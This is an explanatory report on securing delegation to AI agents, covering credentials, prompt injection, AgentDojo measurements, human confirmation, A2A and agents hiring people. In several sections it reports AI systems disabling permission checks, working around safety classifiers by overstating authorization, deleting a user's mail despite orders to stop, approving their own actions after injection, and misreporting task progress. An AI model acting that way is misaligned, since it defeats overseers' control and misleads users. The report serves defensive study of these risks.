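A rule gives weaker protection if the parent agent can switch it off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started subagents with permission checks disabled. In other rare cases, it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task. A model cannot switch off a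 check that runs on the supplier's server when it starts a subagent.

Attenuation also limits what each branch of a chain can do, but not what the branches can do together. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Neither exceeds its limit, but together they buy two. In the laboratory, two subagents with properly restricted €200 tokens could each order the same €184 of buffer, spending €368 in total.

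The ordering agent could split the budget, but with €100 each, neither subagent could buy both bottles. Or every purchase could go through the server that reserves the money. The subagents could then share the budget, but they couldn't buy anything while the server was down.

Limits can also disappear when one system translates them for another. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential and delivers the summary to Bob. Each component followed its own rules. In simplified form, their condition for avoiding this is

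$$E \subseteq P,$$

where $P$ is the set of effects the user approved and $E$ the set that the credentials and checks actually allow. If the supplier offers only a general permission to place orders, $E$ includes a €2,000 order for a centrifuge. The laboratory has to block that order before it reaches the supplier.

### Confused deputies and prompt injection

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. In a standard example from computer security, a compiler has permission to update a billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the billing records.

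Prompt injection can do the same to an agent. Suppose a supplier's page contains planted text that leads the agent to send the buffer to another address. The agent's identity is genuine, its signature is correct, and it has permission to place orders. Holder-bound tokens do not help, because the attacker never steals the token. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. A credential that fixes the delivery address would stop this order, but it would not stop the attacker from steering the agent to an order the credential permits, such as two bottles from an overpriced listing.

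Zhou and Zhang argue that the harness should record which decisions each source may influence. For example, a staff directory may be used to identify which address belongs to the laboratory, while a supplier's page may be used to find a price but not to add a recipient. Restricting the form of an answer is not enough, because even a "yes" or "no" could release confidential data if the question is whether the data may leave the organization.

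CaMeL, one of the systems surveyed, separates planning from the processing of untrusted data. A program tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before each tool call. In the laboratory, it could allow a price from the supplier's page to enter the budget calculation but refuse a delivery address from the same page. This protection depends on accurate records of where data came from and on someone writing suitable rules.

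### AgentDojo and later measurements

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo in 2024, and it became a common test of how well agents resist prompt injection. Its first version has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. They paired each user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which produced 629 security cases. Programs check the outcome, because planted text that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

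The test reports three results:

- Useful work without attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Useful work under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An assessment needs to measure task completion without an attack, task completion under attack, and the attack success rate, since an agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero. In 2024, models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, or 8% with a separate attack detector. Most models' completion rates fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. More capable models also tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often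 failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applied it to 13 models from six providers to test whether security comparisons hold under different conditions. *StepGuard* (2026) places a second model in front of each tool call and measures both attack success and completed work. It also uses AgentDyn, a newer test in which some third-party instructions are helpful. An agent that ignores every instruction in a web page would resist attacks on this test but fail tasks that depend on the helpful ones.

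The same model's resistance to attacks can differ between environments. According to figures VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

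If the attempts had been independent, a 17.8% chance of success on each would have led to at least one success in about 79% of cases after only eight attempts. Some cases therefore probably resisted repeated attacks while others failed after a few. A delegator can learn little from a single average about which kind of case they have, and an attacker who controls a web page can keep trying.

Later models seem more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for these attacks. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warned that the model follows some malicious instructions more readily than its predecessors. In both cases, Anthropic is comparing its own models. A manager choosing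 an agent would also need to know how much useful work each model completes under attack, which a ranking by resistance doesn't measure.

Mythos 5.1 also accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A message such as "the manager has approved this" may lead the model to act, so a program should check that the approval exists. Even a highly resistant model needs a narrow credential, because the model can still be fooled and the credential's limits apply to every request.

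### What credentials can limit in each environment

Software tools offer the narrowest credentials. A token for an inventory API can allow an agent to read one stock record and nothing else, if the API supports that permission.

An agent that works in a person's signed-in browser session can usually reach everything that person can. If the agent uses the manager's session on the supplier's website, it may be able to change the address, use a saved card and read years of orders. Agents that run under a person's account on a local computer raise the same problem, and NIST suggests confining them in a restricted environment. For the supplier's website, the laboratory could create a separate account with no saved cards or past orders. South and colleagues similarly recommend different credentials for different contexts, so that an assistant does not use information from work documents to fill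 in personal forms.

With hired people, the main difficulty is controlling information. A collection code can be limited to one use, at one counter, for one parcel. But if the agent also sends the courier the plate plan, cancelling the code will not erase the courier's copy of the plan. The agent should send only the order number, the collection point and the destination.

Credentials used in a test must not work outside it. The simulated supplier should accept a test card that every real shop rejects, so that a network mistake does not lead to a real purchase. The incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) began with a network mistake, but test credentials alone would not have prevented them, because the models gained access that nobody had given them. The test network must therefore be isolated as well.

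A credential cannot enforce the limits on force, speed, space and materials that a robot needs. An access token could include a maximum force of 20 newtons, but the server that checks the token has no force sensor, so the robot's controller has to measure the force and stop the motor at the limit. A token can also permit the robot to draw from reservoir 3, but it cannot show what a technician poured in this morning.

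Expiry also affects a robot differently. If a purchasing token expires before checkout, the order fails, but if a robot's token expires halfway through a plate, an immediate stop could leave a full pipette tip over the wrong well. Before starting, the controller should check that the token will last for the whole run, and it should always be able to return the arm to a safe position.

### NIST's direction and the problem of several agents

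NIST wants to adapt existing identity standards to agents rather than start again. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project that would use commercially available technology and produce a practical guide. It lists OAuth, the Model Context Protocol and several other standards as candidates. It also invites comments on open questions, including how to define the least authority an agent needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, how an agent can convey its intent, and how to handle delegation "on behalf of" a person. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

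The August post is more definite and recommends that agents have their own identities and short-lived, narrow credentials that work only at the intended service. It also warns that asking people to approve too many requests teaches them to click "allow" without reading. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims, such as a signature of its current code and model, and checking these claims at every critical operation. These checks would help a service detect an altered agent, but an unaltered agent that has followed instructions planted in its input would still pass them.

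Delegated authority is still harder to limit in chains of agents. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post on a security vendor's website, describes agent A calling agent B, which calls service C. The service often receives B's credential but not the limits that the original user set for A. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still under development, as a way to carry that information along the chain and ensure that authority shrinks at each step.

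Even a complete record of each chain would not show what several chains do together. Future of Life Institute (2026), in its response to a NIST request for information, argues that certifying agents one by one can lead to the approval of a system in which compliant agents cause harm when they interact. The two subagents that each buy €184 of buffer are a small example. Within one laboratory, a shared authorization server can stop them. If the courier company uses its own agent, there may be no shared server, and the two organizations would have to agree on who tracks the total. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the project's first phase.

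## Human confirmation before an action

An order can be within every limit on a credential even though the manager would refuse it. Confirmation gives the manager the chance to refuse. Before a specific action runs, the harness requests a person's decision on it and then enforces that decision.

### Five positions for a supervisor

Confirmation is one of five points at which a person can influence an agent's work, and a person can catch different errors at each:

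| Position | What a person can catch | What a person cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | A vague request, such as "buffer" without a concentration | Anything the agent later misreads or discovers |
| Plan approval | An unsuitable supplier or an unnecessary step | A price that changes later, or a departure from the plan |
| Confirmation | A wrong item, amount or recipient in this action | Facts missing from the request; harm from earlier actions |
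| Live monitoring | An agent that is stuck, or a preference the person forgot to state | Actions faster than the person can react, or outside the view |
| Later review | Errors visible in the result or the log | Errors in time to prevent their effects |

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests for single actions. The higher rate for plans does not prove that plan approval catches more danger, since a user may reject a plan just to change a detail.

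People express some preferences only after an agent starts work. Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) often specified a brand of toothpaste only after they saw the agent's choices. But people find it hard to keep monitoring an agent effectively. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), many attentive participants lost track of whether the agent was running, had stopped or was waiting for them. A preliminary study of 12 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people often don't notice when their oversight lapses. Zhu and Cai therefore warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

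### Requests that arrive too late

A request for confirmation is a control only if the answer changes what happens. Let $e_{\text{yes}}$ and $e_{\text{no}}$ be the states of the environment after each answer. If

$$e_{\text{yes}} = e_{\text{no}},$$

the request is a notification. Suppose the agent pays for the buffer and then asks the manager to confirm the order. The supplier has charged the card whatever the manager answers. The manager can still try to cancel, but that is a new action, and the supplier may refuse it.

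*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes agents that return control to users only after consequential actions have begun or finished. A single confirmation request can also come in time to prevent one effect but too late to prevent another. For example, if an agent sends a plate plan and then asks whether to hire a courier, the user can refuse the courier, but this does not retrieve the plan.

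### What a confirmation needs to work

A confirmation that arrives in time can still fail. The person has to see the decisive fact, understand it, have time to consider it and be free to refuse, and the refusal has to take effect. The supplier purchase and the robot run meet these conditions in different ways:

| Condition | Supplier purchase | Liquid-handling run |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the decisive fact | The request shows the product name, quantity, total and address from the checkout page | Someone inspects the robot's deck, because the program does not show which liquid is in the reservoir |
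| Understands it | The manager knows that "10X" means a concentrate | The technician sees a map of the plate, not a list of coordinates |
| Has time | The basket stays open while the manager reads | The robot waits before starting; nobody can review each movement once it runs |
| Can refuse | The manager can reject or change the order | The technician has the authority to delay the run, even with a deadline on Friday |
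| Refusal takes effect | The harness blocks payment through both the API and the browser | The controller will not start without the approval |

Confirmation of the purchase can meet all five conditions on a screen, but confirmation of the robot run needs somebody at the bench. A technician who approves the run from home could check every volume in the program and still miss that a colleague filled the reservoir with water.

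Many requests fail the first two conditions because they show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports in that study. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the requests were uninformative.

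A refusal takes effect only if software outside the model enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to. The scope of a refusal also matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent told not to buy from one shop could reasonably try the next.

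### Magentic-UI

Microsoft built an open-source research prototype around these positions. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a lead agent that directs other agents to browse the web, run code and handle files. The lead agent first shows the user an editable plan in plain language and does nothing until the user accepts it. The user can later pause the work or take over the browser.

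A component called the action guard decides when to ask for confirmation. Developers label each type of action in advance:

1. If an action is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, the system asks the user.
2. If it is never irreversible, such as scrolling, the system runs it.
3. If it may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a model judges whether to ask.

The last category includes the click that pays for an order, so the protection of purchases depends on the model's judgment.

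Twelve people tried the system on tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six thought that adding an item to the basket did not need approval, but participants endorsed approval for payments, emails and subscriptions. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no. One participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site but decided to trust the result and did not act.

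Mozannar and colleagues also tested whether an agent does better when it can ask for help. They replaced the user with a second model that had extra information about each of 162 research tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Some of the gain did not come from these requests, since the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The experiment supports having agents occasionally ask a knowledgeable person for help, but it did not measure whether people catch bad actions.

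No attack succeeded against the default configuration in 24 attack scenarios. That configuration combined the action guard with isolated containers and a browser without saved logins, so the test did not measure the effect of confirmation alone. When the researchers disabled the protections, planted instructions got the system to log into its own web interface and approve its own actions, so an approval button has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach.

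### Progress reports during a task

A supervisor who is not watching relies on what the agent reports. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested such reports on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent had to end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers worked out the correct tag from the state of the environment.

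GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged the stage of the task correctly at 90.6% to 99.4% of checkpoints before acting and 87.3% to 88.9% after completion, but at only 5.8% to 11.5% in the middle of the task. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags were for a stage before the agent had changed anything. Most of the other wrong tags marked the task as complete too early.

Reporting a completed action as pending could make a confirmation ineffective. If the agent says it is "ready to order" after it has placed the order, the manager will believe they can still refuse without consequence.

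GPT-6 Astra tagged every mid-task checkpoint correctly once the researchers removed formatting that their strict check rejected. After the task was complete, it was right only 48.1% of the time, and its wrong tags gave an earlier stage of the task. A manager who believed such a report might tell the agent to finish an order that had already gone through.

The wrong tags do not show that the models meant to deceive anyone. In a second, scripted test, Wang and colleagues found that much of the mid-task decline came from missing reports and from agents that took the next action instead of reporting. Telling the models the true stage generally did not close the gap. The tags were meant for software, so ordinary messages to a person may be more or less accurate. In either case, the harness should read the order history and show it to the manager next to the agent's report.

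### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic's August 2026 post reports 97%. A high approval rate is not itself a failure, because most requests are probably harmless. Testing whether users notice harmful requests requires deliberately inserting some.

Anthropic tested human confirmation with 1,053 paid testers in a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue cannot explain the whole result, since most testers failed to refuse the command even early in a session. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made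 them less careful.

Yan found much better performance among 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. About a third approved an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass, and 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, which many may have considered helpful. Excluding the call, they blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions.

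Two design differences could explain much of the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. Unrequested actions also made up more than a third of the day, so participants had reason to expect them. A manager whose agent is nearly always right has less reason to expect them, and so is closer to Anthropic's testers.

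Experience also changes how people handle confirmation requests. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let all actions run without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic interprets this as a move from confirmation to monitoring, which is a more favorable reading than neglect.

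Later review shows a similar drift. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period. Improvements in the agents' code may justify some of the increase, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

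### How often to ask

Mozannar and colleagues want a person to review every irreversible or potentially harmful action. Anthropic argues that frequent approval requests teach people to approve actions without checking them, and automated review has been the default for many Claude Code users since August. A model checks each action that simple rules have not already cleared, and a person takes over after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

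The main evidence for automated review is that the model blocked 89% of the planted commands that the testers saw. People also avoid constant permission requests in riskier ways, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. A sandbox, which confines an agent to an isolated area, can replace many requests with a hard limit. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), sandboxing reduced Claude Code's requests by 84%, though the protection depends on someone configuring the sandbox correctly.

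Supporters of confirmation can point to actions that automated review misses. In an earlier test, Anthropic's automated reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In these cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic says the system does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that users often have little or no control over such reviewers.

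Yan's experiment gives mixed evidence for the claim that fewer requests make people more careful. In one group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to participants, including all 7 unrequested ones. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 seconds in the group that was asked about every action, yet they blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions (53.9%). A third group set standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. This was a weak test of hard limits, because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The experiment's 18 actions were also probably too few to produce the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50.

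The two sides agree about the most dangerous actions and disagree mainly about the middle. A request is worthwhile if

$$p\,c\,L > k,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the action is wrong, $c$ the probability that the person catches the error, $L$ the loss this prevents and $k$ the cost of the interruption. Suppose one in twenty €184 orders is wrong and each interruption costs €2 of the manager's time. At Yan's catch rate of 59.6%, a request saves about €5.50 on average, but at Anthropic's 13.6% it saves only €1.25. Unnecessary requests do further damage if they lower $c$ for the important ones.

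A hard limit works regardless of $c$, so the credential should enforce the €200 budget. It is better to ask a person whether this buffer suits Friday's plate.

### Workable rates in the five environments

For the laboratory job, that reasoning leads to three requests:

| Environment | What can run without asking | When to ask | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | Reading stock records; reversible changes within set limits | Before an irreversible change | 0 for the stock lookup |
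| Live screen | Browsing and filling the basket | Before payment | 1 |
| Hired people | Comparing couriers | Before sending the brief and the offer | 1 |
| Simulated world | Everything inside a resettable simulator | Not during the dry run | 0 |
| Robot | Movements within the controller's limits | Before the run, after someone has checked the deck | 1 |

Asking before each of the 96 wells would be worse than asking once. At 8 seconds per request, the technician would spend about 13 minutes clicking, and more than 40 of the requests would come after the fiftieth. The measurements of approval come from coding and a scripted day of errands, so the rates for couriers and robots are inferred and have not been tested with supervisors.

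A reasonable number of requests per job can still add up to too many. A laboratory that runs 20 such jobs a day would send its manager 60 requests. It could divide them among several people, as Yu and colleagues suggest for code review, or set tighter limits and ask only about unusual orders. It could also measure how often the manager catches errors by occasionally sending a request with the wrong item code, which the harness would block even if the manager approved it.

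## Accepting work from other agents and from hired people

The courier can start once the manager approves the brief, but the manager still has to decide whether to keep what arrives. Acceptance is the delegator's decision, based on evidence, that returned work meets the brief. Only the delegator can make that decision, even when a contractor has reported the work complete. For example, the courier may truthfully report a delivery that the manager then refuses because a bottle is cracked. Both sides need to know the acceptance criteria before the work begins, and a refusal has little effect once the manager has paid.

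### Why contractors are harder to check than tools

A courier can save money by skipping the cold box, whereas an inventory API has no such incentive to return a false stock figure. Economists call the courier's case a principal-agent problem: a principal hires someone (the "agent", in the economists' sense) whose interests differ from the principal's and whose actions the principal cannot fully see. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the idea to AI and suggests that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden goals that conflict with their users' instructions. But a contractor's agent has a different user. The courier company's agent works for the courier company, which may care more about filling the van than keeping it cold.

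Contractors can also hire contractors. If the laboratory's agent hires the courier company's agent, which then hires a driver, the driver receives the laboratory's brief second-hand. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in such a chain may carry out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, without asking whether it still makes sense. "Keep at 2–8 °C" could become "keep cool" and then "handle with care", and the driver could follow the last version faithfully. An agent may also be reluctant to challenge a request, so it may not ask about a temperature missing from the brief. The driver's report then returns through the same chain, and the tests of overclaiming showed that the final report still needs checking when subagents are used.

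A delegator should therefore consider how hard the result will be to check when choosing who does the work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that easily verified tasks can go to contractors the delegator does not trust, while others need a trusted contractor or expensive oversight. For example, it is much easier to count two bottles at the door than to confirm that they stayed cold all afternoon.

### The Agent2Agent task lifecycle

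Agent2Agent (A2A), the open protocol that keeps a contractor's internal workings hidden, defines how a task moves from first contact to a final status. Google released it in April 2025. According to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, version 1.0 became final in March 2026 and more than 150 organisations support the protocol. If the courier company had an A2A agent, the errand would go like this:

1. The laboratory's agent downloads the courier agent's Agent Card from a fixed web address. The card lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in.
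2. The laboratory's agent sends the brief in a message. The courier's agent creates a task with its own ID, which is first "submitted" and then "working".
3. If the courier's agent needs a delivery address or a login, it pauses the task as "input required" or "authentication required".
4. The courier's agent returns its output, such as a delivery record, as an artifact attached to the task.
5. The task ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected".

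A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines nine task states, including one for tasks whose status is unknown. None of them means that the delegator has accepted the work. "Rejected" means that the contractor declined the task, and "completed" means that the contractor judged that it had finished successfully. A completed task takes no further messages, so a manager who finds a warm bottle has to complain in a new task, which can refer to the old one.

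The contractor's agent also decides which messages stay in the task's history, and under the specification, clients should not rely on messages for critical information. The laboratory should therefore store its own copy of the brief and every reply. A request to cancel may fail. The contractor's agent is also not required to detect duplicate messages, so if the connection drops and the laboratory's agent resends the brief, two couriers could turn up.

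A "completed" status shows only that the contractor's system reported success at a particular time. A valid signature on an Agent Card shows that the holder of a particular key signed that exact card. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, explains that anyone who altered or replaced an unsigned card could send the client to another server, remove a login requirement or advertise skills the real agent lacks. A signature doesn't show that the card's claims are true, since a company with no cold boxes can sign a card that offers chilled delivery. Signing and checking are also both optional, and a client that skips the check gains nothing from the signature.

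### An evidence package for the courier

Suppose the buffer contains an ingredient that heat destroys. The manager could require the following package before accepting the delivery:

| Item | What it shows | How it can be true while the buffer is spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | The courier agreed to carry two bottles of BUF-1X at 2–8 °C by 15:00 | The brief did not ask the courier to check whether the bottles were cold at collection |
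| Identity | The registered courier collected the box | The right person left it in the sun |
| Chain of authority | The manager authorised the agent, which authorised the company, which authorised the driver | An authorised driver can still mishandle a box |
| Timestamps | Collection at 13:10, delivery at 14:40 | Ninety minutes in a hot van is long enough to cause damage |
| Receipt | A colleague signed for two sealed bottles | Heat damage is invisible through the seal |
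| Temperature record | A logger in the box read 4–6 °C throughout | The logger lay against the ice pack and the bottles did not |
| Acceptance test | A technician measured the correct acidity | The damaged ingredient does not affect acidity |

All seven items can be true at once. If the supplier left the bottles out of the refrigerator overnight, the courier could do everything right and still deliver spoiled buffer. More photographs and signatures from the journey would not reveal the problem, because it happened before the journey began.

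The technician could learn more by first trying a little of the buffer in a few wells, with a sample whose result is already known, before committing the whole plate. This uses some buffer and time, but it can detect damage from the warehouse as well as from the van. The manager should also decide whether to accept the courier's delivery separately from whether to accept the supplier's product, so that the courier doesn't lose a fee because of the supplier's mistake.

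Providing evidence also takes effort. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks on online markets where AI agents can hire people, all but one of them on a site called RentAHuman. Of these tasks, 57.8% asked for written confirmation, 37.1% for a photograph, 30.9% for proof of identity and 10.7% for proof of location. Written confirmation, the most common request, is the evidence least independent of the worker because it is the worker's own statement. Repeated checks or availability were required in 19.4% of tasks, which is not apparent from the advertised price. The study covers what requesters asked for, not what workers sent or whether anyone paid them.

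A temperature logger inside the box gives the laboratory better evidence about the buffer than tracking the courier's phone does. It also intrudes less on the courier, because it does not record where they go after the delivery.

### Independence and correlated error

Instead of testing the buffer, the manager might ask a second agent to review the evidence package. How much this helps depends on whether the two agents make the same mistakes. If each misses a spoiled delivery with probability $q$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

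$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q).$$

If two reviewers each miss $q = 20\%$ of spoiled deliveries and their errors are independent, 4% of spoiled deliveries get past both. If their errors are perfectly correlated, 20% get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

Zhu and Cai argue that copies of one model are likely to make correlated errors because they share training data and often prompts, tools and sources. A copy given the role of "critic" is not an external verifier if it reads the same misleading material. Zhu and Cai do not measure the correlation, but an experiment on a related question allows a rough estimate.

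Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five ways of organising several agents built on the same model. The agents answered questions that require combining several facts. Each side had the same limit on thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while reasoning. Average accuracy over four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two sets of questions was:

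| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Chain of workers | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, no arrangement could do useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens the single agent did best, and at 10,000 debate and parallel roles did almost as well. Some of the advantage other studies report for teams of agents may therefore come from letting them use more computation.

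Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that agents derive from $C$ and pass to each other. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer, but they cannot add any. The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it sees. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, the chain of workers did better than the single agent.

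The paper also reports that with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent and the chain of workers were both wrong on 714 of 1,175 questions. Independent errors at the same rates would have produced about 561 joint failures. The correlation between their errors is about 0.61. Two reviewers with that correlation, each missing 20% of spoiled deliveries, would both miss about 14%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

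This estimate probably overstates the effect of sharing a model, because unrelated models would also fail on hard questions. According to Tran and Kiela, the two arrangements pursued different wrong answers when both failed, so the manager could still treat a disagreement between them as a warning.

The experiment also covered only text questions, without tools or images. Its token limits were maximums that models did not have to use, and its count of Gemini's thinking tokens is approximate. It measured how well agents answer questions, not how well they check someone else's work. The robot tests showed that a second copy can still be useful if it gets a narrower question and has no stake in the first agent's plan.

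The theorem applies only when the extra agents work from the same information, as when three copies of a model interpret the courier's photograph. An agent that reads a separate temperature logger adds an observation that was not part of $C$. Zhu and Cai similarly find the case for several agents strongest when they have different permissions, models, sensors or owners.

### What agents and their users hire people to do

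In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 public tasks collected from RentAHuman on 20 February, two weeks after it launched. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels: 47 through the Model Context Protocol and 52 through API keys. The other 204 came through the website. A person can use an API key and a bot can operate a website, so these figures do not show how many tasks autonomous agents posted. However, one account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, which suggests automation.

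The two researchers labelled the tasks independently and sorted the abusive ones into six categories:

| Category | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phone an institution and send its answers to an automated system |
| Account fraud | 8 | Create email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1, with 500 places |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Pass a crypto exchange's identity check through a referral link |
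| Impersonation | 4 | Attend job interviews as someone else |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | Help with one-time passcodes |

These categories add up to 35 tasks, but the study counts 51 abusive tasks when it tests screening rules, so the share could be about 12% or about 17%. Some labels are also debatable. For example, the researchers labeled a request to meet someone in Barcelona with a cold drink as security-relevant, although it may have been harmless.

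Seven simple rules, such as flagging requests to move the conversation to another app, caught all 51 tasks with one false alarm. But Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the same tasks, so this is weak evidence of how well they would work on new ones. The study also covers only one platform over 14 days, and 57.1% of the tasks date from launch week. It shows that people or agents tried to buy these services, but not how common such requests are elsewhere.

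YeckehZaare's snapshot from May is larger but also comes almost entirely from RentAHuman, because the other two markets he searched were nearly empty. Only 72 of 779 tasks had a site label identifying the requester as an agent or bot. These labels are unreliable. In February, all 99 programmatic tasks were labeled "human", so the low count in May does not show that programmatic posting declined.

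### Authority that a hired person adds

A hired person can defeat the purpose of attenuation without breaking the rule. The authority the manager passes down does not grow, but the person also has their own. The courier has an identity card, a phone number and personal accounts, and can walk into a building. If the harness prevents the laboratory's agent from opening a supplier account, the agent could pay someone to open one. Zhu and Cai warn that agents can buy physical presence, identity-dependent access or social influence beyond the technical limits on their own software.

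The laboratory should therefore treat hiring as a separate permission. It could let the agent book deliveries between named addresses but not write free-form tasks. The harness could also apply the agent's own restrictions to each brief, so that the agent cannot pay anyone to do what it is not allowed to do itself.

People also need information before they can meaningfully consent to a task. Nearly every requester on RentAHuman was labelled "human", so workers could not tell whether an agent was hiring them. Workers may also not know a task's purpose. A request to check opening hours looks the same whether the requester wants to visit a library or plan a burglary. Mehta and Deshkumar propose accurate labels, which would show workers whether an agent is hiring them but not what the task is for.

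RentAHuman holds payment in escrow until the requester releases it. This protects workers only if they start after the requester has accepted their application. One of the researchers applied for a task by following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Of 37 tasks marked "completed" on the site, 35 had no filled places. The researchers suspect that requesters often take work without paying, although some may have closed tasks that nobody had done. They propose that once people have applied, a requester should not be able to withdraw the money without formally rejecting the work.

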